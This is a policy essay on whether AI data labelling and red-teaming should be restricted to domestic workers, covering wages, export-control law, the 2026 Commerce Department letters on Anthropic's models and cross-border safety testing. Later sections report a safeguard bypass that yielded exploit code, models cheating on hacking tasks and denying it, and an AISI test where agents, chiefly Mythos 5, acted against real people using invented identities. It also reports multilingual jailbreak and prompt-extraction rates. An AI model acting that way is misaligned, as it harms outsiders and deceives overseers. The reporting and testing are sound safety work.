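Supporters of domestic-only rules often promise good jobs, as politicians do for state bans on sending public work offshore. AWU-CWA and TechEquity give reasons to doubt this promise. In their data, the median worker had 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 25% relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid. More than a fifth had been homeless at some point because they could not afford housing.

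Hourly rates overstate what some of these workers earn. Only 30% received pay for time when no tasks were available. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight without pay earns $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour. More than half received no pay for the tests they took to qualify for work.

The work is also insecure. Almost a third of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months, appealed, received what looked like an automatic reply, and returned only when a manager intervened. A worker for the vendor Telus earned $14 an hour in Missouri and expected to lose the job when the state's minimum wage rose to $15.

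The survey probably exaggerates the problems, because the researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, where unhappy workers may be more likely to respond. Oxford Economics invited a random selection of workers, but only from one platform, and Scale AI helped prepare its survey. The respondents to that survey were more positive about the work, and 64% thought it offered good opportunities for progression. Oxford Economics' report gives no figures for hourly pay or health insurance.

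Workers in both surveys liked choosing their own hours, which matters most to parents, carers and people with disabilities. Most also needed the money. In the Outlier survey, 87% used their earnings to cover living costs. Requiring data workers to work in secure offices would take away the flexibility that attracted many of them.

A domestic-only rule would not by itself raise pay. Vendors could use independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or workers' compensation under American employment law. About a fifth of the workers in the union survey were contractors. Extra demand for American workers might raise wages, but so many people are already waiting for tasks that the effect on general work could be small.

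Workers have won better terms in other ways. In 2023, with the union's support, people who rate Google's search results had their pay raised from as little as $10 an hour to $14. A year later, contractors at Accenture who write help pages for Google won a contract with six weeks' severance pay, 30 days' notice of layoffs and a ban on software that tracks their typing. A legislator who wants good jobs could make the rule require a wage floor and pay for waiting time. At $25 an hour, a million comparisons would cost $2.1 million, which is still a trivial sum for a large developer.

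Moving safety labelling to a domestic workforce would also expose those workers to its psychological harm. In the union survey, 62% of workers said their employer offered no mental health support. One Telus worker described watching videos of people dying and cats being tortured, and feared that refusing such tasks would mean having no work.

Poor conditions also affect the data. Most workers had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One said they had five minutes to check videos that could last three hours. If an American worker rushes through a comparison to avoid working unpaid, the developer pays more for a worse label.

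### What workers abroad would lose

The million comparisons would provide about 40 full-time jobs for a year in either country. Moving the work from Nairobi to Ohio would cost Kenyans up to $167,000 in wages and pay Americans $1.25 million. The lost wages may still matter more to the Kenyans who depended on them than the new wages would to the Americans, since many of the Kenyans would struggle to find other work.

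A large part of Kenya's technology workforce labels data. When Koebler visited Nairobi in early 2026, almost everyone he spoke to had done data labelling or content moderation, or knew someone who had. A sudden withdrawal of work, like Meta's from Sama, would be especially painful in Kenya. Legislators could soften the loss by phasing in a domestic-only rule over several years, or by applying it only to new contracts.

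Many of the jobs are bad. Koebler interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography and then worked a second job pretending to be an AI companion in sexual conversations with strangers. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and eventually stopped working for AI companies.

Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. A domestic-only rule in the United States would meet none of these demands, because it would end the work.

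Workers in Latin America have similar complaints. Mushro surveyed 30 data workers in the region in 2025, and 71% had two or more jobs. Half said they were paid for their work only sometimes or infrequently. Women most often mentioned low pay and a lack of benefits, followed by irregular work. One Venezuelan mother usually logged on at four in the morning because tasks could be gone if she was 15 minutes late. The sample is tiny and Mushro is affiliated with the vendor Sapien, but the findings closely resemble what American workers reported about unpaid waiting.

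AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that data workers in the United States and poorer countries face similar conditions. That seems right about insecurity and secrecy, but less so about pay, since $15 an hour buys more in most of America than a few dollars a day buys in Nairobi. Among other things, they recommend paying workers for all time worked, giving them a fair way to appeal suspensions, and making technology companies legally responsible when their contractors mistreat people. They also call for workers to organise across borders, and do not ask to exclude foreign workers.

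Developers could meet some of these demands cheaply. Raising pay from $2 to $5 an hour would add $250,000 to the cost of a million comparisons, less than a quarter of the cost of moving the work to Americans at $15. The raise would address complaints about exploitation without taking anyone's job, but it would not address legislators' concerns about espionage.

### South Korea, China and Finland

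Other countries have built domestic data workforces, usually with public money or unusually cheap labour.

In 2020, partly to create jobs during the pandemic, the South Korean government launched the Data Dam, a programme to collect data and make it available to companies. It planned to spend 18.1 trillion won (about $15 billion at the time) and create 389,000 jobs by 2025, though those totals covered much more than labelling. One part of the programme paid companies to build training datasets, which they published on a public website called AI Hub. Many of the labellers worked from home for a fee per item. Critics doubted that such jobs would last and compared the work to sewing eyes onto dolls, a common kind of low-paid home work in South Korea's past.

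Because the state paid for AI Hub's datasets, small Korean companies and universities can use them without bearing the whole cost of labelling. A domestic-only rule would not provide this benefit. An American legislator worried about the effect on start-ups could fund shared datasets in the same way without restricting anyone's hiring.

China has treated labelling as a way to develop poorer regions. In 2024 its National Data Administration chose seven cities to host labelling bases: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. The government later set the industry a target of more than 20% annual growth until 2027. Chinese companies can keep the work in the country and still save money by moving it inland, where wages are lower than in Beijing or Shanghai. American wages also vary by region, but they are far above Kenyan levels everywhere in the country.

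Workers in an entirely domestic workforce can still have little choice about the work. Rest of World reported in 2023 that vocational schools in China were sending students to label data as interns, often for very low pay, and that some needed the internship to graduate.

Metroc, a Finnish company that helps builders find new construction projects, needed people to read Finnish articles and answer simple questions about them, so that its AI model could learn to recognise relevant news. Vendors in poorer countries had few workers who could read Finnish, and the company couldn't afford ordinary Finnish wages, so it turned to prisons. Wired reported in 2023 that inmates who volunteered earned €1.54 (about $1.67) an hour, the usual rate for prison work and roughly what Kenyan workers earned for labelling ChatGPT's text.

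## When export control law restricts foreign workers' access to AI models

American export control law already keeps some data work away from foreign persons. A company needs a government licence before it gives them certain technical information. The need for a licence depends mainly on what the worker would learn, and most data work doesn't reveal information that requires one.

### The civilian and military rules

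The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items, such as advanced chips, that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other military items on the State Department's U.S. Munitions List. Both sets of regulations apply to information as well as objects.

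| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | "Technology": information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item | "Technical data": information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a military item |
| Country to which a foreign person belongs | The most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency | Every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency |
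| Exempt public information | Anything published without limits on further sharing, such as an open website | Only information that reached the public through listed channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and some university research |

Under either set of rules, the source of information does not affect whether it is controlled. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that a detailed design for a missile guidance system is controlled even if a chatbot wrote it.

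The EAR and the ITAR can treat the same person's nationality differently. Suppose an engineer who was born an Iranian citizen later became a Canadian one and now works in Texas on a work visa. She counts as Canadian under the EAR but as both Canadian and Iranian under the ITAR, and the State Department normally refuses licences for Iran. If she got a green card, she would become a U.S. person, and her employer could show her controlled information in Texas without a licence under either regime.

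Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), showing controlled technology to a Canadian on a work visa in Texas counts as a deemed export to Canada, even if she never leaves the state. A company can release technology by showing someone a drawing or explaining a process over the phone, but the foreign person has to learn something about the technology. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. The deemed export rule also covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which computers run.

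Under the EAR, whether a company needs a licence depends on the technology, the country, the recipient and the intended use. Just Security gives an example in which sending a piece of information to a Canadian in Canada might need no licence, showing it to a South African in the United States might need one, and sending it to a Russian in Russia might be illegal. Under the ITAR, a company needs approval or a specific exemption to share controlled information with almost any foreign person. Civil liability under the EAR is strict, so a company can owe a penalty even if it thought a worker was American.

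Companies that hold controlled information and have foreign staff often write a technology control plan, which sets out who may access the information and under what conditions. Just Security recommends that an AI developer's plan include logs of how staff use internal models, screening of personnel, digital and physical security, training in export law, and regular audits. A data vendor's plan might put one project's files in a separate system, give passwords only to people cleared to see them, and record every file they open. The plan keeps foreign persons away from the information or within the limits of the company's existing licence, but it doesn't replace a licence.

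### Applying the rules to three tasks

A company that wants to hire a foreign data worker should first list everything the worker would receive, including the instructions and any replies from the model. It then needs to check whether any of this is controlled information that is not already public. The worker's nationality and location matter only if some of it is.

A worker ranking two chatbot answers about combining medicines receives the question, the answers and a grading guide. Facts about common drug interactions are widely published and aren't export-controlled, so a developer can send this task to Nairobi without an export licence.

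Some technical answers are riskier. The Law Reform Institute put plain questions to models from four leading American developers, and every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data for at least one category of military item. The institute didn't test the answers by building anything. Developers also can't safely assume that an answer is public because anyone could have asked for it. Just Security points out that a reply goes to one person and may combine scattered facts into something nobody has published. A developer could deal with this by assigning questions about radar or missile guidance to U.S. persons in the United States and the rest to anyone.

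Suppose a defence company wants people to outline a missile launcher in 10,000 photographs so that a drone can recognise it. If the photographs come from news sites and military parades, a foreign labeller can probably do the work. If some were taken inside the factory and show how the guidance unit fits together, they are likely to be technical data, and the company would need State Department approval to show them to a foreign person, whether in the United States or abroad.

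The labelling guide needs the same check. A thirty-page description of the heat patterns the drone is designed to detect could be technical data even if every photograph is public. The company could send the public photographs abroad with a simpler guide and keep the factory photographs for U.S. persons at home. The ITAR would let a green card holder label the factory photographs, so a citizens-only rule would be stricter than export law, although a defence contract may require it.

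Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its outputs, and on any access to it. A red-teamer who tests an unreleased model through a web page never receives the weights, so controls on weights would mostly affect the developer's own foreign engineers. No general rule currently controls weights. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

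The model's replies are more likely to require a licence. A foreign tester who asks an unreleased model to design a radar component might receive controlled information, particularly as unreleased models can lack the safeguards that developers add before launch. A tester who tries to make the model insult customers will not. Licences are therefore most likely to be needed for tests of weapons and hacking abilities.

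Access on its own had never needed a licence, whatever the tester asked. In June 2026 the Commerce Department changed that for two models.

### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

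The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its own tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities.

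At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company needed an "individually-validated license" before exporting either of two AI models or giving any foreign national access to them, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

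Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence the published rules do not require. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

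Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter would also have stopped some data work. A lawyer in Nairobi who used Fable to grade its answers would have needed a licence, and so would an Indian contractor doing the same in California. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed to check AI users' nationality. A version of the advice on Mondaq warned that foreign contractors could cause a deemed export even by using a controlled model indirectly, for example through a company tool that passes their requests to it. It's less clear whether Anthropic could have given the Nairobi lawyer a spreadsheet of answers that Fable had already written, because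 Lutnick restricted the models without mentioning individual answers.

Foreigners had also helped to make Fable safer. The British government's AI Security Institute was one of the groups that tested Fable's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Under the letter, the institute's British staff would have needed a licence to test them again. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

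Lutnick relaxed the rule for Mythos 5 on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, for "their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic still had Mythos 5 switched off for everyone else, so an Indian engineer at an approved organisation could use it when most American citizens could not. Because the exemption was for employees, foreign contractors at a data vendor would probably still have needed a licence. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted.

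The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after it had switched them off for everyone, including Americans. By then it had trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what, if anything, the company had done to keep foreign nationals out. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, but Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. The main change Anthropic described was the new filter, which works the same way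 for Americans and foreigners.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's first letter gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an EAR provision covering items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

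Members of Congress doubted that Commerce had followed the procedure for the first. On 18 June two Republicans and two Democrats sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the same section of the act requires before the government identifies a technology for control. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one. His answer leaves open whether a letter can impose interim controls under that section without following its procedure.

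The second ground had more factual support but did not fit the order. Officials feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That fear does not explain why a programmer from a country such as Canada would also need a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear some basis, but the firm knows of no earlier case in which the government used such a ground to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

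Both grounds also assume that someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. But in advisory opinions on other software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that a foreigner who uses a program on a company's server has not received an export, as long as no technology or source code reaches the user. Companies that sell online software came to rely on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June.

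Fable's users never saw its weights or code. The government could argue that they might still extract its abilities through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak, because the EAR exclude object code from the deemed export rule even though people can work out source code from it with enough effort. The argument is weaker still for a single data worker, who often can't choose the questions.

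A narrower theory would treat dangerous replies, rather than the model itself, as the export. Rozenshtein suggested that a reply could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem with access, because the user clearly receives the reply. But it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters could not stop such replies, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

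The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though Congress sometimes passes laws merely to remove doubt.

In November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre when anyone involved knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's earlier opinions on computing power without fully reversing them. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access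 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes a rule about chips and servers, which would not require a licence for a data worker in Manila who ranks a chatbot's answers.

A court could still decide whether the June order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because some of its developers, Canadians working from Canada, had lost access to the models. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Legion argues that Commerce went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, and that the models are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic emergencies protects from some trade restrictions.

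The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the court may decide there is nothing left to cancel, although courts sometimes hear such cases when the government could easily do the same thing again. Kessler gave Legion some support on that point in July, when he told Congress that the bureau still had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models.

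### What the precedent supports

Supporters of a domestic-only rule can draw one good argument from the June episode. If a foreign customer needs a licence to use a powerful model with its safeguards on, it seems odd to let a foreign red-teamer use an earlier version without safeguards. The argument is strongest for unreleased models with dangerous abilities. It is not relevant to who should label cars in street footage or rank answers about French cooking.

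Export law also treats countries differently. Under the EAR, a company may be free to share something with a Canadian that it could never share with a Russian, and it can apply for a licence in cases between these extremes. A domestic-only rule would exclude both the Canadian and the Russian. Even Lutnick's order, which at first restricted every foreigner, soon exempted those whose employers the government trusted. Just Security argues for going further by vetting foreign staff according to the risk each poses.

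Licences would suit data projects that can wait for them, such as a sensitive project that needs three foreign radiologists for six months. A vendor that hires people at 45 minutes' notice cannot apply for a licence each time, so it would probably stop hiring foreigners for any controlled task, even people who would have received a licence.

Export control law restricts what a worker can learn, so it does not prevent sabotage. A labeller in Nairobi can deliberately mark violent passages as acceptable without receiving any controlled information, and so can an American. The law also does not protect American jobs or make labels more accurate, so a legislator with any of these aims would need a different legal basis.

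Data vendors might be able to separate their workers by nationality even though Anthropic failed to separate its users. Fable was a consumer product with hundreds of millions of users, and Anthropic had never asked them for passports. Mercor already runs background checks on its contractors and could ask for proof of status before assigning a controlled task, as long as it followed discrimination law. The check would be much less reliable if Mercor passed the work to a subcontractor or if a worker shared an account with someone abroad. Mercor would also need to have the check in place before a letter arrived, because it could not check a thousand contractors in 90 minutes.

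## Who may test AI models for weapons and hacking abilities

Nationality rules are easier to justify for red-teaming than for any other data work. Red-teamers try to make a model produce material the developer wants nobody to have, some of which may be export-controlled, while labellers see what the developer sends them. The law on nuclear weapons is stricter, because the Atomic Energy Act treats most information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. That may well include a chatbot's answers.

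A tester's notes are sensitive even if the model's answers contain no secrets. A record of which attacks worked would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop, at least until the developer fixes the faults. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the company's protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, is redacted to leave out information that could help attackers.

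Testers may also keep their access after they stop needing it. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) studied how outsiders get access to the most advanced models, drawing on workshops with 39 experts. Developers have no standard way to monitor or revoke this access, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A hacker could steal a forgotten password as easily from a former tester in Ohio as from one in London.

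### The nuclear classifier

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after America's nuclear weapons. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not easily find out alone, because judging a model's answers on this subject can require classified knowledge.

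NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about reactors, nuclear medicine or policy. They kept the list's security classification low enough for Anthropic's team to see it, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier.

Anthropic and the NNSA still had to check the classifier without showing each other their secrets. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

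| Information | NNSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified weapons knowledge | Yes | No |
| List of warning signs | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial prompts and the classifier's scores | Yes | Yes |
| Users' real conversations | No | Yes |

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful weapons prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of all the prompts must have been harmful, because the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed account for the whole 3.8% error rate. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4%. That would matter in practice because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless.

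Once the classifier was monitoring real users, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system classified these as harmless after reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

Only the NNSA's part of the project required security clearances, which are held almost entirely by US citizens. In its account, Anthropic mentions no citizenship requirement for the staff who built the classifier, although a list like the NNSA's could still be export-controlled. Requiring citizenship for the whole project would have done little to protect the classified material, since Anthropic's staff never received it.

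### British tests of American models

In April 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) agreed with its U.S. counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year the two tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to AISI. Developers take part voluntarily. CAISI has since made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

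The British testers have had far more access than an ordinary data worker. Anthropic gave both the UK and US institutes early versions of its safety filters and models with no safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institutes also received lists of known weaknesses, the specific requests that Anthropic prohibits, and the filters' scores during testing. At busy times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's engineers. Such access is unusual. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside testers often get limited access, little information and little time.

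The institutes found several ways past the filters. Anthropic fixed some individually, but one exposed a more general weakness that led the company to redesign its safeguards. Anthropic credits the British and American testers together, so it is unclear how many of these faults the Americans would have found alone.

AISI's own work is better evidence of what would have been lost under a citizens-only rule. In 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at simulated multi-step cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations. In July AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not acknowledge it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A developer that doesn't know about the cheating may overestimate what its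 model can do.

The United States also learns about foreign models from this partnership. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

The security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a testing system on 28 July 2026, and then reviewed 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, AI agents had acted without permission against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In one run, Mythos 5 used invented identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer did not approve it, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers'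 hacking filters, and it acknowledged that these choices partly enabled the behaviour.

AISI then repeated the exercise in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly. The findings were useful information about American products, but they came from an accident that could have hurt someone.

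OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, during OpenAI's own hacking tests in the same month as the accident, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Better isolation of the test systems would have helped in both countries, which weakens any argument an American could make from the accident against lending unprotected models to foreigners.

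### When Washington asked to test first

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. It was the first Anthropic model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the U.S. government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official whose explanation began, "Because they're American companies".

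The government's other, better reason was that a model that finds software flaws could find them in federal systems, which officials wanted to secure before sharing the model with partners. That justifies testing at home first, but not excluding an ally permanently.

Even if AISI only has to wait until a model is on sale, any serious fault it finds may already have reached users. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). By 11 October the administration had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

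A citizens-only rule would have kept AISI's British staff out of testing for longer, including any at the San Francisco office that AISI announced in 2024. A rule based on location would have let those in San Francisco keep testing.

Such a rule might also leave the public knowing less. The White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting advanced models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported doubts about whether CAISI could still publish its findings. Americans may have to rely on a British government website to learn how well a new model can hack.

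### Faults that English tests miss

The British work depends on technical skill and trust between governments. Singapore has organised two of the largest red-teaming exercises in which testers mainly need to know a language and a place.

The first exercise, in late 2024, tested four models for cultural bias, including Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. According to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) by IMDA, the government agency that ran the exercise, 54 experts from nine Asian countries met in Singapore and 308 people took part online. The experts worked in English and a language of their own country, and wrote as ordinary users rather than attackers. Reviewers accepted 1,335 of the experts' 2,209 reports of biased answers, and 1,887 of 3,104 from the online stage.

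Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successful attempts. The testers' greater fluency in their own languages may explain part of the gap. But they also looked for things that tests designed in North America or Western Europe seldom cover, such as bias about caste in India or about people from particular provinces in China and South Korea. The models readily repeated flattering stereotypes, such as claims about which South Korean province has the best-looking people. An American tester might not recognise such an answer as a stereotype.

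In January 2026 Singapore invited more than 80 testers from 14 countries to extract hidden information from simulated apps. Each tester tried seven challenges in English and the same seven in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates for four categories of attack, with a simple average of 38% in English and 46% in the regional languages. In one technical category, the rates were 22% in English and 53% in the regional languages. Attacks that relied on social norms succeeded more often in English, at 38% against 26%.

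IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one app did not reveal its secret to a tester for 1.09 hours in English but revealed it immediately in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This is a single case, and the apps used fairly small models, but a developer that tested only in English would have thought the app much safer than it was for Cambodian users.

A vendor can't cover Asia's languages by hiring a few bilingual people in California, because knowing one foreign language does not qualify someone to test models in another. The Vietnamese team solved its easy challenges within 30 minutes, but the same approach did not work nearly as well in Malay.

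Government institutes from nine places, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, found smaller gaps when they tested two openly available models in ten languages. The tests, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy. Safety results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of those in English. But in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. An automatic check that looked only for the warning could count such an answer as safe. The institutes used another AI model to judge the answers and found that people still had to check its work, especially in subtle cases.

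Foreign experts can contribute to a test without operating the model. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and worked on the Kiswahili data, while Singapore and Britain led the testing. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no record of Kenya running the models itself. This division of labour limits what foreign testers can learn about a model, but Adan and colleagues object that it also leaves them dependent on others, because they supply knowledge without controlling the methods, the computers or whether the work continues. A developer that divides the work this way for security could at least credit and pay the contributors properly, and let them see how the model performed on their tasks.

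### A test for sorting projects

Anyone writing a rule for red-teaming can sort projects with three questions, asked in this order:

1. Does the tester need secret knowledge to write the questions or judge the answers? If so, the work needs people with security clearances in a secure place.
2. Could the tester receive controlled information, a model without safeguards, or a list of serious weaknesses? If so, the developer should limit access to vetted people and get any export licence it needs. U.S. persons working in the United States are the simplest choice, but a trusted foreign institute may be a better one.
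3. Does the work mainly need knowledge of a language or place? If so, the developer should choose testers for that knowledge, whatever their nationality.

If all three answers are no, ordinary contracts and security are enough. Much public red-teaming falls into this category. Gray Swan (2025), a company that ran an open contest with AISI, counted 62,000 successful attacks on 22 anonymous models from 1.8 million attempts. The prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 for each success. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 American exercise open to all U.S. residents.

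| Project | First question that gets a "yes" | Suitable testers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers about nuclear weapon design | Secret knowledge | Government specialists with clearances |
| Testing an unreleased model's hacking abilities without safeguards | Sensitive material | Vetted U.S. persons or a trusted foreign institute |
| Testing a public chatbot for caste bias in Hindi | Language and place | People who know India well |
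| Trying to make a shopping assistant insult customers in English | None | Anyone with suitable training |

The order matters because some projects get more than one "yes". Suppose a developer wants to know whether its nuclear filter works in Korean. A translator in Seoul could write harmless questions about reactors and news events to check for false alarms. A Korean speaker with an American clearance could write the dangerous questions and read the replies. If no such person is available, the NNSA's specialists could write the dangerous questions in English and translate them with software on a secure computer, though that might miss the phrasing a Korean speaker would use.

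## Defence contracts that limit work to citizens or cleared staff

Anyone who works with the Pentagon's classified information needs a security clearance, and anyone who handles its most sensitive unclassified data must be a citizen or meet a similar condition. Both restrictions can apply to data work, because the armed forces buy labelled images and run AI models on their own systems.

### Clearances and sensitive unclassified systems

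Before granting a clearance, the government checks the applicant's finances, criminal record, foreign contacts and anything else that might make them unreliable or open to pressure. A citizenship rule involves no such check. Even people with a clearance may see a particular secret document only if their job requires it. A labelling project could apply the same principle by letting workers open only the images assigned to them.

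A company that holds classified material must also have a facility clearance, and officials check whether foreigners own or influence it. Staff usually handle the material in approved rooms on approved networks, so they can't label classified images at home. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending the ownership checks to unclassified contracts, which could affect as many as 37,740 contractors and subcontractors, according to Howard, a lawyer at the firm Wiley. The checks would not stop an American-owned vendor from hiring foreign labellers.
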